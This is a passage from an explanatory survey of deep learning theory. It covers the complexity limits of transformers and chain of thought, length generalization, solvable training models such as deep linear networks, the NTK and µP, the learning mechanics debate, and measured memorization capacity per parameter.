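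The remaining idealization is that the model can write without limit, whereas real models have a maximum text length, for example 256,000 tokens. This is not a strong objection by itself, since a laptop also has finite memory and we still call it a general-purpose computer. The bigger weakness is that Turing completeness puts no limit on how many tokens a task takes. It is also proved for parameters that a mathematician chose, which training may never produce.

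### The limit for models that answer at once

A model that answers without writing anything first can compute only with its layers. To describe what it can do, theorists compare it with circuits made of simple gates, each of which turns a set of yes-or-no values into a single one. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve in a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input is. Each gate can take a majority vote over any number of values. The number of gates may grow with the length of the input, but only as fast as a polynomial such as *n*³. Deciding whether most of a million bits are ones takes one step. Less obviously, TC⁰ also includes multiplying two long numbers.

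Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if each of its internal numbers has at most a constant multiple of log *n* bits, where *n* is the number of input tokens. That is enough bits to write down a position in the text. In outline, the proof replaces each layer with gates. Attention computes weighted averages over the input, which a fixed number of majority steps can do, and the feed-forward layer is simpler. Since the number of layers doesn't depend on the input, the total number of steps doesn't either.

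Making the model wider doesn't get around the limit, because the circuit still has a fixed number of steps even if the width grows as a polynomial in *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the way transformers process all positions in parallel, which also makes them practical to train.

### Tracking five objects

Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE. Swapping the first and second gives BACDE, then swapping the second and third gives BCADE, and then swapping the first and third gives ACBDE. If we do the first two swaps in the opposite order, followed by the same third swap, we get BACDE instead. So the final order can't be worked out just by counting how often each swap occurs, which majority gates could do easily.

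The obvious method goes through the swaps one at a time, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 steps. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs. Any two successive rearrangements are equivalent to one, so 1,000 swaps become 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds only one remains. Doubling the number of swaps adds only one round, but TC⁰ requires the number of rounds to stay the same however many swaps there are.

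Nobody has found a method with a fixed number of rounds. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) describes this task as the formal version of the cups-and-balls game and cites Barrington's 1986 result that the task is complete for the class NC¹. That class contains the problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates and depth that grows as log *n*. Completeness means that a TC⁰ solution to the cups would yield one for every problem in NC¹. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but nobody has proved it. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it is even open whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

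If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, then for any transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision that answers at once, there is a length beyond which it gets some series of swaps among five objects wrong. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) notes that a shortcut of fixed depth exists for four objects or fewer, because their possible rearrangements form a solvable group, which has a simpler algebraic structure.

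### What a chain of thought adds

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. Each written token joins the input, so one run through the layers can use the results of earlier runs. In the cup game, the model can write down the current order after every swap. It then only has to apply the next swap to the last written order, which takes a fixed amount of work. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the general result that the layers limit how many computations a model can do in succession without written steps, and that writing *T* tokens raises this limit to *T*.

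*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how what a transformer can compute depends on the number of chain-of-thought tokens it generates. It proves that logarithmically many steps, relative to input length, add little. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) sharpens this result, proving that a transformer with that many steps stays within TC⁰.

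| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | Example for *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Linear | 1,000 | The cup game, and any task that requires remembering one of a fixed number of states; nothing that takes much more than *n*² time |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000 (for *n*²) | Exactly the problems in P |

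The proofs that a transformer can do something use a slightly idealized network, for example one in which attention splits its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest. Running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is also likely to be impractical, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with hard attention needs a chain of thought that grows in proportion to the input to compute parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. In hard attention, each attention head (one of the parallel attention computations in a layer) takes information from a single position. The proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture. It shows that with a shorter chain, fixing some of the input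 bits would settle the model's answer while other bits remained free. But flipping any one bit changes the parity, so the model would be wrong on some inputs.

They also trained transformers with ordinary attention on strings of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when the chain gave the running parity after every bit, or after every second or third bit, but not when it gave the parity much less often. The theorem doesn't cover these models, but the pattern is similar.

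### More layers, loops and blank tokens

The method of combining neighbours suggests that a transformer could track objects without writing anything if it had a few more layers for longer inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers are enough for an input of *n* tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up, so 32 layers can handle 64 tokens and 80 layers about 262,000. The paper's own figures, 107 and 440,000, leave out the rounding. Each of these networks still fails at some greater length, which is consistent with the TC⁰ limit, but that length can be far beyond the inputs people use.

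The extra layers don't need their own parameters. A looped transformer repeats the same block of layers, and Merrill and Sabharwal proved that it can do tracking if the number of repetitions grows logarithmically with input length. If the conjecture holds, the same number of chain-of-thought steps is not enough. The two differ because a repetition updates every position in the text, while a chain-of-thought step adds one token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can do every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations.

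Blank tokens are a third way to add computation. If we append meaningless symbols to the input, the transformer can use their positions in parallel as working space. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that with polynomially many blanks, an idealized transformer of fixed depth can solve every problem in TC⁰. The earlier theorem had established only that it can't solve problems outside TC⁰. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that, at fixed depth and with enough blanks, expressive power depends only on whether precision grows with the input.

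Blank tokens let a transformer do more computation in parallel, but only extra layers or loops let it do more steps in sequence. With both blank tokens and enough layers, it can solve larger problems. A 32-layer transformer can decide whether a path connects two points in any graph of up to 128 points, but the construction uses 128³ blank tokens, or about two million.

### A limit that needs no conjecture

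Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit on transformers with several layers that doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. Their task is a series of lookups in which each result determines which entry to read in the next table. The input lists the tables in reverse order of use, followed by the query. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the network processes each table before any information about which entry to read is available.

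They showed that a transformer with *L* layers can't do *L* such lookups unless its size grows as a power of the text's length. With *L* + 1 layers, a far smaller network is enough. A single-layer network that writes *L* intermediate results is also enough, so this is an unconditional proof that a chain of thought helps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a related result for searching a graph, a set of connected points, where a two-layer transformer can be much smaller than a one-layer transformer.

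However, Chen and colleagues' bound is too weak to constrain real models. They measure a network's size by multiplying the number of attention heads, the length of each head's vectors and the bits of precision. For a network with *L* layers and an input of *n* tokens, the theorem rules out only sizes up to *n* to the power 2^(−4*L*). With two layers and a million tokens, that limit is 1.06, and any usable network is larger. The theorem shows that depth matters in principle, but we can't use it to calculate how many layers a particular task needs.

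### Representable but not learned

Transformers can fail to learn functions that they can represent, such as parity. Parity lies in TC⁰, and theorists have constructed a transformer that computes it. But experimenters have repeatedly found that transformers trained without a chain of thought do not learn it for long strings.

Flipping any single bit of the input changes its parity, which makes parity as sensitive as a function can be. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that transformers computing such functions sit in very steep minima of the loss, where a small change in the parameters ruins the result, and that these minima get steeper as the input gets longer. Training on the majority function, where a single bit rarely changes the answer, does not show this pattern.

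*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer with random parameters, as at the start of training, almost certainly computes a function with some low-sensitivity inputs. These are strings for which few single-bit changes alter the output. Parity has no such inputs, so the paper concludes that it is unlearnable. Parity is therefore within the transformer's expressive capacity but, for long inputs, outside its effective capacity.

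Theory and training results agree better for the task of tracking five objects. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million series of rearrangements and recorded the greatest length at which each model was still at least 95% accurate. For the best model at each depth, doubling this length required 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their construction. Doubling the width of a 6-layer model added only about 7 tokens. On the fitted line, 24 layers reach about 310 tokens, while the construction guarantees only 16. The construction therefore gives a lower limit on the length a given depth can handle and does not predict where a trained model will fail.

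Other training set-ups do worse. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), a standard transformer trained on series of 1 to 16 rearrangements did no better than chance on series longer than 8.

### From short inputs to long ones

Many models that master short inputs fail on longer ones of the same kind. A task's membership in TC⁰ doesn't predict whether it will have this problem. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that all the tasks in one test set are in TC⁰, yet trained models generalize to longer inputs on only some of them.

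C-RASP is a better predictor. It is a small programming language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. Majority has a program in C-RASP, but parity does not. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that if a task has such a program, an idealized learning procedure that trains on long enough inputs will find a solution that also works on longer ones. The prediction has held up well in experiments with ordinary training. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained models on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high on tasks with a C-RASP program and fell steadily on the others as the strings got longer.

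The theory is weaker on how long the training inputs must be. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first numerical bounds, but only for particular cases such as some two-layer transformers. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports a proof that no algorithm can compute the required length for every C-RASP task.

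*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two fixed-precision transformers agree on all inputs up to a certain finite length, they agree on every longer input too. But training covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits. According to the studies that *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) reviews, more data and larger models don't reliably improve generalization to longer inputs either.

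A chain of thought removes the theoretical obstacle to tracking objects, but it doesn't make models reliable. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* describes a test in which ten models read five documents, each with 1,000 room swaps. Three models solved all five by reasoning alone, and five solved at most one. The theorem assumes that every written step is correct, and theorems about expressive capacity don't address how often a model makes mistakes. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, it completes 1,000 steps without a mistake in only 37% of attempts. At 99.99%, it succeeds in 90%.

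### Why a worst-case limit rarely predicts a benchmark score

A benchmark score is usually a model's average over a fixed set of test problems, while a worst-case theorem is about whether the model is right on every input of every length. Five cups allow ten different swaps, so there are 10²⁰ possible series of 20 swaps. A model that got only one of these series wrong would not solve the task in the theorem's sense, but it would almost certainly score 100% on any test we could run.

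Benchmark problems are also usually short, while the limits apply only beyond some length that the theorems don't specify. Taken literally, the limits are even stricter for real models than for the ones discussed above, because the precision of real models doesn't grow with the input. With fixed precision, a transformer that answers at once can't compute even the majority function on inputs of every length. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider the fixed-precision limits less informative for comparing kinds of transformer.

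Ordinary problems also often allow shortcuts. Suppose a benchmark asks where an object is at the end of a story, and in 90% of the stories the object moves only once. A model that picks the last place mentioned with the object could score 90% without tracking its moves. If the benchmark lets models reason in writing before they answer, the TC⁰ limit doesn't apply.

A low score is just as hard to interpret, because a model can fail at a task its architecture can represent, as with parity. To find out whether a theoretical limit is responsible, we have to vary the quantity the theorem is about, such as input length or number of layers, and see whether accuracy changes as predicted, rather than average accuracy over problems of different lengths.

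## Solvable models of how networks learn

Transformers can represent parity, but they do not learn it for long inputs when trained, so an explanation of what models can do has to account for training. Nobody can solve the equations of training for a real model, so theorists simplify the network until they can. Simon and colleagues compare this to how physicists solve the hydrogen atom exactly and use it to build intuition about more complicated systems.

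Two simplified models have been especially productive. A deep linear network omits the nonlinear functions. A linearized network keeps them but treats the output as a linear function of the parameters.

### Why strong patterns come first

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another:

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x

The product of the matrices in a deep linear network is itself a matrix, so depth adds nothing to what the network can represent. But depth changes how the network learns, because the gradient of the loss with respect to each matrix depends on the values of all the others. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) therefore describes these networks as a tractable model of how depth in particular affects learning.

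In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the equations for a network with two matrices. They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs with some strength *s*. If the inputs are names of living things and the outputs are their properties, a strong pattern might link all the animals to movement, and a weak one might link canaries to singing.

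Let *a* be the weight of a pattern in the first matrix and *b* its weight in the second. The network has learned the pattern when *ab* = *s*. For gradient descent with very small steps on the squared error, the equations are

τ d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*)  and  τ d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*)

where τ sets the unit of time. The remaining error, *s* − *ab*, drives both weights, but *a* also changes in proportion to *b*, and *b* in proportion to *a*. If both start near zero, they hardly move at first. As each grows it speeds up the other, until little error remains. If the two start out equal, their product *u* = *ab* follows

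τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

The solution is an S-shaped curve, and the time it takes to learn a pattern is roughly proportional to 1/*s*. Suppose one pattern has strength 4, another has strength 1, and *u* starts at 0.001 for both. By the time the network has learned 90% of the strong pattern, it has learned only 1.4% of the weak one. A network with a single matrix follows the equation τ d*w*/d*t* = *s* − *w* instead. The gap between *w* and *s* then shrinks at the same proportional rate for every *s*, and the network learns both patterns at the same pace, so the order of learning depends on depth as well as on the data.

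The solution also accounts for the long plateaus and sudden improvements that researchers often see in training. The same equation applies throughout, so a sudden drop in error need not mean that a new process has begun. If the layer between the two matrices has too few neurons to hold every pattern, the network ends up learning only the strongest ones. Gradient descent can't get stuck in a worse minimum, because every other point where the gradient is zero is unstable.

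These results assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the starting values line up with the patterns, which keeps the patterns from interfering with each other. Saxe and colleagues tested the formula against networks that started from small random values, including a nonlinear one, using 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree. The simulated curves matched the formula reasonably well, with some delay. Saxe and colleagues caution that the nonlinear network's agreement probably depends on the task.

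*Neural networks* (2023) reports that deep linear networks reproduce, at least qualitatively, the way infants learn broad categories before finer ones. Simon and colleagues note that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions first, and that small initial weights and greater depth strengthen this tendency in the models theorists have studied. The tendency may help a network on new data, since learning strong patterns first can let it pick up much of the signal before it fits the noise. But a deep linear network can't represent whether exactly one of two inputs is on, so it can't be a complete model of how a transformer learns more complicated functions.

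### The neural tangent kernel

A linearized network can compute nonlinear functions of its input. It approximates the real network by extending the slopes at the start of training, just as a tangent extends the slope of a curve at one point:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the list of starting parameters, and ∇f contains the slope of the output, rather than of the loss, for each parameter. Training on one example changes the output for another to the extent that their slopes point the same way, which the neural tangent kernel measures:

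K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

If K is large for two photographs of dogs, learning the label of one moves the prediction for the other.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that under a particular scaling of the parameters, this kernel approaches a fixed formula as the layers get wider and stays constant during training. In a very wide network, many tiny parameter changes add up to a large change in the output, so no parameter has to move far enough to alter the slopes much. When the network is trained on squared error, its error splits into components that shrink independently as e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the component's strength in the kernel. After 5 units of time, a component with λ = 1 has less than 1% of its error left, while one with λ = 0.01 still has 95%.

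According to Simon and colleagues, theorists can accurately predict a linearized network's test error from its kernel and the structure of the data. The predictions reproduce double descent and the power-law improvement that real networks show as they get more data. For ordinary networks, *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) finds that the match between a task and the untrained network's kernel is a good guide to how hard the task will be for that network compared with other tasks. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning keeps language models close to the linearized regime. If so, the kernel may be more useful for explaining some kinds of post-training than for explaining pretraining.

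However, the kernel is a poor model of how real networks improve with data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained an image network to distinguish dogs from horses and compared it with its linearized version and the infinite-width kernel. In each case the test error fell roughly as *n*^(−β), where *n* is the number of training images.

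| Model | β | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0.307 | About 10 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | About 26 times |
| Linearized network | 0.185 | About 42 times |

Making the network wider did not close the gap. Networks with widths of 16 and 1,024 had nearly equal exponents, 0.276 and 0.279. With the number of training images fixed at 4,000, greater width first lowered the error and then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. Vyas and colleagues also recomputed the kernel as the network trained, and the kernel kept improving through most of training. The network was therefore changing its internal features, which the theory holds fixed. They tested only two-class image tasks and do not claim that the gap appears for all data.

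Fixed features are inefficient when only a few aspects of the input matter. Suppose a label depends on one direction among 1,000. A real network can learn to align its neurons with that direction, but the kernels of standard networks treat all directions alike. *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) explains that these kernels cannot adapt to such low-dimensional structure.

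### Lazy and rich training

Training is called lazy when the linearized network remains accurate to the end. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that lazy training depends on the scale of the network's output and does not require a wide network. If the output starts at zero and is multiplied by a factor α, the parameters have to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change in output. When α is large, they move so little that the slopes hardly change, and the linearized network remains accurate.

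Simon and colleagues illustrate this by reproducing an experiment from that paper in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher has three hidden neurons, each sensitive to one direction in a two-dimensional input. The student has 200, and its output is

f(x) = (α/200) Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and wᵢ is the direction to which neuron *i* is sensitive. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grow considerably and gather around the teacher's three directions, which is called rich training. With α = 30, they hardly move, even though the loss falls. The rich student has found the features that generated the data, while the lazy one has fitted the data by reweighting features it was given at random.

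The original experiment varied the size of the starting parameters instead of α. In a version with 100-dimensional inputs, the student did worse on new data as training became lazier, until it matched the linearized model. Chizat and colleagues found that image networks also did worse when made lazy, so they think it unlikely that lazy training explains the success of deep learning. *Is deeper better?* (2020) found that test error approached the kernel's prediction when the learning rate was small enough, while larger rates produced feature learning.

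An infinitely wide network can still learn features instead of being lazy. Jacot and colleagues' result assumes that the output weights shrink as 1/√width. If they shrink as 1/width instead, the parameters have to move further to compensate, and the features still change in the limit. Theorists then describe the neurons as a population instead of following each one. They have solved some special cases, such as tasks where the answer depends on a single direction in the input, and proved that networks can learn these tasks from fewer examples than kernels need.

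There is still no general theory of feature learning. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no unified framework covers networks that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their parameters. The first open problem listed in Telgarsky's *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory* is to determine the conditions under which gradient descent learns features.

Many theorists nevertheless expect infinite networks to be good models of finite ones, with the difference acting like the error from a coarse grid in a weather simulation. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. Vyas and colleagues found that some finite networks beat the infinite-width kernel, but this doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the kernel describes only the lazy limit, and infinite-width networks in the rich limit can learn features too. Refuting it would require showing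 that finite size has a general benefit that can't be obtained any other way.

### Reusing a learning rate in a larger model

The distinction between lazy and rich limits has a practical use in choosing the learning rate, which developers have to set before training. Trying many values on a very large model is too expensive, and developers can't simply copy the best value from a small model, because a neuron in a wider layer adds up more inputs. If an update moves all of a neuron's weights by a similar amount in a helpful direction, the neuron's total changes in proportion to the number of inputs, so a step that suits a narrow network can be much too large for a wide one.

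Maximal update parameterization, or µP, adjusts starting values and learning rates for width. It writes a learning rate as

η = η₀ · width^*c*

where η₀ is the part to tune and theory supplies the exponent *c*. Simon and colleagues explain that theorists found the exponents by asking which choices keep training from either stalling or blowing up as width goes to infinity. All such choices lead to one of two limits, one with frozen features and one in which features evolve. µP gives the limit in which they evolve.

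Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2022 test by Yang and colleagues, who trained transformers of different widths on Wikipedia text. As the models got wider, the best learning rate fell under the standard scheme but stayed nearly constant under µP, so a developer could tune η₀ on a narrow model and use the same value in a wide one.

The proof concerns infinite width and doesn't explain why the best learning rate stabilizes so early as width grows. Real models have widths far smaller than the number of examples they train on. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a small set of statistics stabilizes quickly with width and approximately determines the best settings, but they regard this as only a step towards an explanation. For very deep networks, theorists can keep training stable by dividing each layer's contribution by either the depth or its square root. These choices produce different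 solutions in transformers, and it is unclear which limit is more important. A developer can't tell from the best learning rate which abilities the finished model will have.

### The edge of stability

The learning rate also limits the curvature at which gradient descent can converge. The loss ½*hx*² has curvature *h* and slope *hx*, so each step with learning rate η multiplies *x* by 1 − η*h*. The steps diverge when *h* exceeds 2/η, which is 20 for η = 0.1. At that learning rate, a curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so *x* jumps from side to side as it approaches the minimum, while a curvature of 21 gives −1.1, so each jump is bigger than the last.

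The sharpness of a network's loss is its largest curvature in any direction of parameter space. Simon and colleagues describe experiments from 2021 in which Cohen and colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set for every step. The sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovered at or just above that value, which is called the edge of stability. Smaller steps led to sharper regions, consistent with this formula.

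In a simple valley, training would diverge beyond the threshold, but in a network the curvature in one direction can depend on the position in another. Suppose the loss is ½*h*(*y*)*x*², where the curvature *h* increases with *y*. Its slope in the *y* direction is ½*h*′(*y*)*x*², so larger swings in *x* push *y* harder towards lower curvature. As the valley flattens, the swings shrink again. Damian and colleagues worked out a general version of this mechanism in 2022. More recently, Cohen and colleagues found that a continuous version of gradient descent with a penalty on curvature closely matches the training path of realistic networks, apart from the oscillations. Such detailed predictions of how parameters move are rare in the theory of real networks.

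Theorists understand less well why sharpness rises in the first place. They have proved that it does in deep linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation for realistic ones. The best results also apply to training that uses the entire dataset at each step, whereas developers train language models on small batches, usually with optimizers that adapt the step size for each parameter. Theorists have not finished extending the theory to this kind of training.

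We also don't know how curvature affects performance on new data. Steering training towards flatter regions sometimes improves it, and a popular explanation is that flatness itself makes solutions generalize better. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher in the field, suggests that flatness may be only a proxy for some more fundamental property. The match between theory and the training path doesn't settle this, because it concerns how the parameters move, not why the resulting function works.

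### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think these results belong to an emerging theory, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with classical and statistical mechanics. Compression bounds give guarantees about a network after training, while learning mechanics is meant to explain how training produced it. The theory would start from the equations of training and predict averages that researchers can measure, such as loss or sharpness. It would sacrifice worst-case guarantees to predict typical behaviour accurately.

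They support the thesis with five lines of evidence and list open questions they expect such a theory to answer within a decade. Some of the main ones appear here.

| Line of evidence | Example | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable settings | Deep linear and linearized networks | Is there a general solvable model of deep, nonlinear learning? |
| Informative limits | Lazy and rich training at infinite width | Are finite networks approximations to infinite ones? |
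| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws and the edge of stability | Can theory predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance? |
| Understanding of training settings | µP | Can theory eliminate all settings that now need tuning? |
| Behaviour shared by many systems | Similar internal representations in different networks | Which measure of similarity is the right one? |

The evidence is uneven because solvable models and limits are theory, whereas shared behaviour and many of the empirical laws are observations that still need a theory. Someone may eventually derive them from more basic equations, as Newton did for Kepler's laws, but finding a regularity doesn't guarantee this.

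Proponents of the proposed theory, learning mechanics, expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, and they say that explaining a whole language model will take considerable time. Until then, they hope for "local theories" of individual parts, as with µP. They also expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to explain what a model's internal features mean. They compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology.

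Singular learning theory has a similar goal but uses different mathematics. It builds on work by Sumio Watanabe and takes a Bayesian view, in which learning updates probabilities over possible parameters. A model is singular when different parameters can give exactly the same function, as in the two-matrix network above, where every pair with *ab* = *s* fits equally well. The best solutions then form a curve instead of a single point, and standard statistical approximations fail because they assume a single bowl-shaped minimum. Researchers in this field try to explain training as a series of transitions governed by the geometry of such solutions. Simon and colleagues think the two communities could share tools.

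### How much the theory explains

*Quick Paper Review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, accepts that there may be some theory of deep learning but doubts that it will be broad or useful. It argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts experimenters already knew, and that engineers have not found it useful for large language models. It makes an exception for methods like µP, but adds that people could also have found these by experiment or from simple models.

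The criticism is fair about practical usefulness, though the evidence from engineers consists of private conversations. Simon and colleagues list a few other uses, including new optimizers and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. The objection about simple models is weaker, because the reviewer's example is a derivation from multilayer linear networks, and one aim of learning mechanics is to find results in such networks that carry over to real ones.

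A more serious objection is that the programme is not meant to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so auditors could not use it to check a model. Simon and colleagues concede much of this and leave such questions to mechanistic interpretability, which they hope to help by clarifying what a "feature" is and explaining how internal mechanisms form during training. But even a theory that correctly predicted a network's loss and sharpness would not necessarily reveal whether the network adds numbers by looking up stored answers or by carrying digits.

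### The call for a theory of data

Some researchers think the missing part is a theory of data. They argue that deep learning works with many architectures and training methods, so the explanation must be some property of real-world data. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* adds that theorists now understand the learning process fairly well but still can't explain advanced language models, which suggests that the important complexity is elsewhere. For example, writing Ruby code is obviously more similar to writing Python code than to designing a jet turbine, but it's unclear how we could work this out from the loss function for each task alone.

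The reviewer gives three replies:

- Theory was already sophisticated in 2016 and failed then too, and the random-label experiments of that year had already shown that architecture and training method alone can't explain generalization. More failures of the same kind add little.
- Much simpler models of how networks store features have proved more productive than the heavy mathematics.
- If theories of learning have not been useful, there is no obvious reason to expect more from a theory of data, or even to assume that an adequate explanation exists.

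The reviewer also points out that the no-free-lunch theorem, which the commenter invokes, applies to the learner as well, since a rock cannot generalize from any dataset.

Simon and colleagues respond that a theory of data and a theory of learning are both necessary. They list some regularities that a theory of data might start from. Word frequencies in many languages follow a power law, images and sounds have similar structure at several scales, and both text and images can be modelled as hierarchies of parts. But nobody can yet use these regularities to derive what a transformer will learn from a given text. *thoughts on learning mechanics* finds no satisfying theory of data so far. The closest candidate it names is the single-index model, where the output depends on one direction in the input. This model is very far from describing language.

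The deep linear network is evidence that both theories are needed. Predicting what it learns first requires knowing the strengths of the patterns in the data. But the data alone is not enough to predict the order, because a single-matrix network trained on the same data learns every pattern at the same pace.

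## Experiments that measure how much a model can store

Nobody knows how much of the information in ordinary text follows patterns and how much is arbitrary, which is one reason it is so hard to build a theory of data. Experimenters can avoid this problem by generating data whose information content they know exactly, training a model on it and measuring how many bits the model retains. Most such measurements give transformers a storage capacity of between 2 and 4 bits per parameter. That is far too little for a large model to store all its training text, but enough for it to store many individual passages.

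### Counting bits with random strings

The usual test of memorization is whether someone can get a model to output a passage from its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that a model can give the right answer to a sum it has never seen, so output alone doesn't prove storage. They measure compression instead. A language model can serve as a code for text, in which a token with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. If a trained model shortens a passage more than knowledge of the language in general would, the difference must be information about that passage. They call this unintended memorization:

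mem(x) = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

Here θ̂ is the trained model, θ is a reference model that stands for the true source of the data, and H is the length of the shortest description of the passage *x* given the models after the bar. No one can compute this length, so Morris and colleagues estimate it from the probabilities the models give to *x*. For the second term, they use whichever model gives the higher probability. Information the trained model has about the source as a whole, rather than this particular sample, counts as generalization.

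Random strings contain no patterns to generalize from, so a model can only learn them by memorizing them. Each string in the experiment had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore takes 11 bits to encode and the whole string takes 704, and no reference model can use fewer on average. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, it can encode the string in only 64 bits, which means it has memorized the other 640.

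Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of strings. The models memorized small sets completely. As the sets grew, the total number of memorized bits levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. The models averaged 3.51 bits per parameter when each parameter took up 16 bits of memory and 3.83 when it took up 32, so doubling the memory increased capacity by only 9%. Individual 16-bit models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. These figures are lower limits, because gradient descent may miss parameter settings that would store more.

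### Counting facts about invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people, trained models on them and estimated how many bits of the people's attributes, such as dates of birth, each model had learned. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports a later experiment with the same kind of data, in which one person's attributes, not counting the name, amount to about 47.6 bits.

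*Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that language models stored about 2 bits per parameter, even after Allen-Zhu and Li rounded each parameter to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 10 million parameters could hold the attributes of roughly 420,000 people. None of the paper's GPT-2 models, which had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width.

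The training text for these models stated each fact 1,000 times, in varying sentences. With only 100 such exposures, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter, although they had room for more. A later paper in the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), compares architectures at 100 exposures because longer training evens out their differences. A capacity figure measured after few exposures therefore partly reflects how fast a model learns.

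The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter measure different things. Morris and colleagues, who found 3.6, count every bit the model saves when it is used to compress a string, and every token of a random string is information. Allen-Zhu and Li, who found 2, count only the information in the facts, though their models also needed parameters to learn to read and write the sentences around them.

The amount of training also differed. About 36,000 strings would be just enough to fill Morris and colleagues' model with 6.9 million parameters, and training on that set would use each string about 57,000 times.

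### Does capacity grow exponentially?

In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, turned the procedure around by fixing the data and searching for the smallest model that memorizes all of it. Their data were random triples with the form of (Paris, capital of, France), and the model had to supply the third item from the first two. They used sets of 45 to 49,920 triples and allowed up to 40,000 exposures. For a transformer with one layer, the smallest sufficient width, which is the length of each token's vector, followed

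width ≈ 2.76 ln(*N* + 80.6) − 10.1

where *N* is the number of triples. Doubling a large set therefore takes only about two more numbers per vector. Basareh and colleagues conclude that capacity grows exponentially with width and that language models may hold substantially more than earlier estimates suggest.

This formula leaves out most of the model's parameters, so it doesn't rule out a fixed number of bits per parameter. Every person, place or thing in the triples had its own token, so the embedding table grew with the data. In the largest experiment, the table contained 99% of the model's parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted all parameters, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for every set of 1,560 triples or more, with signs that the figure was levelling off.

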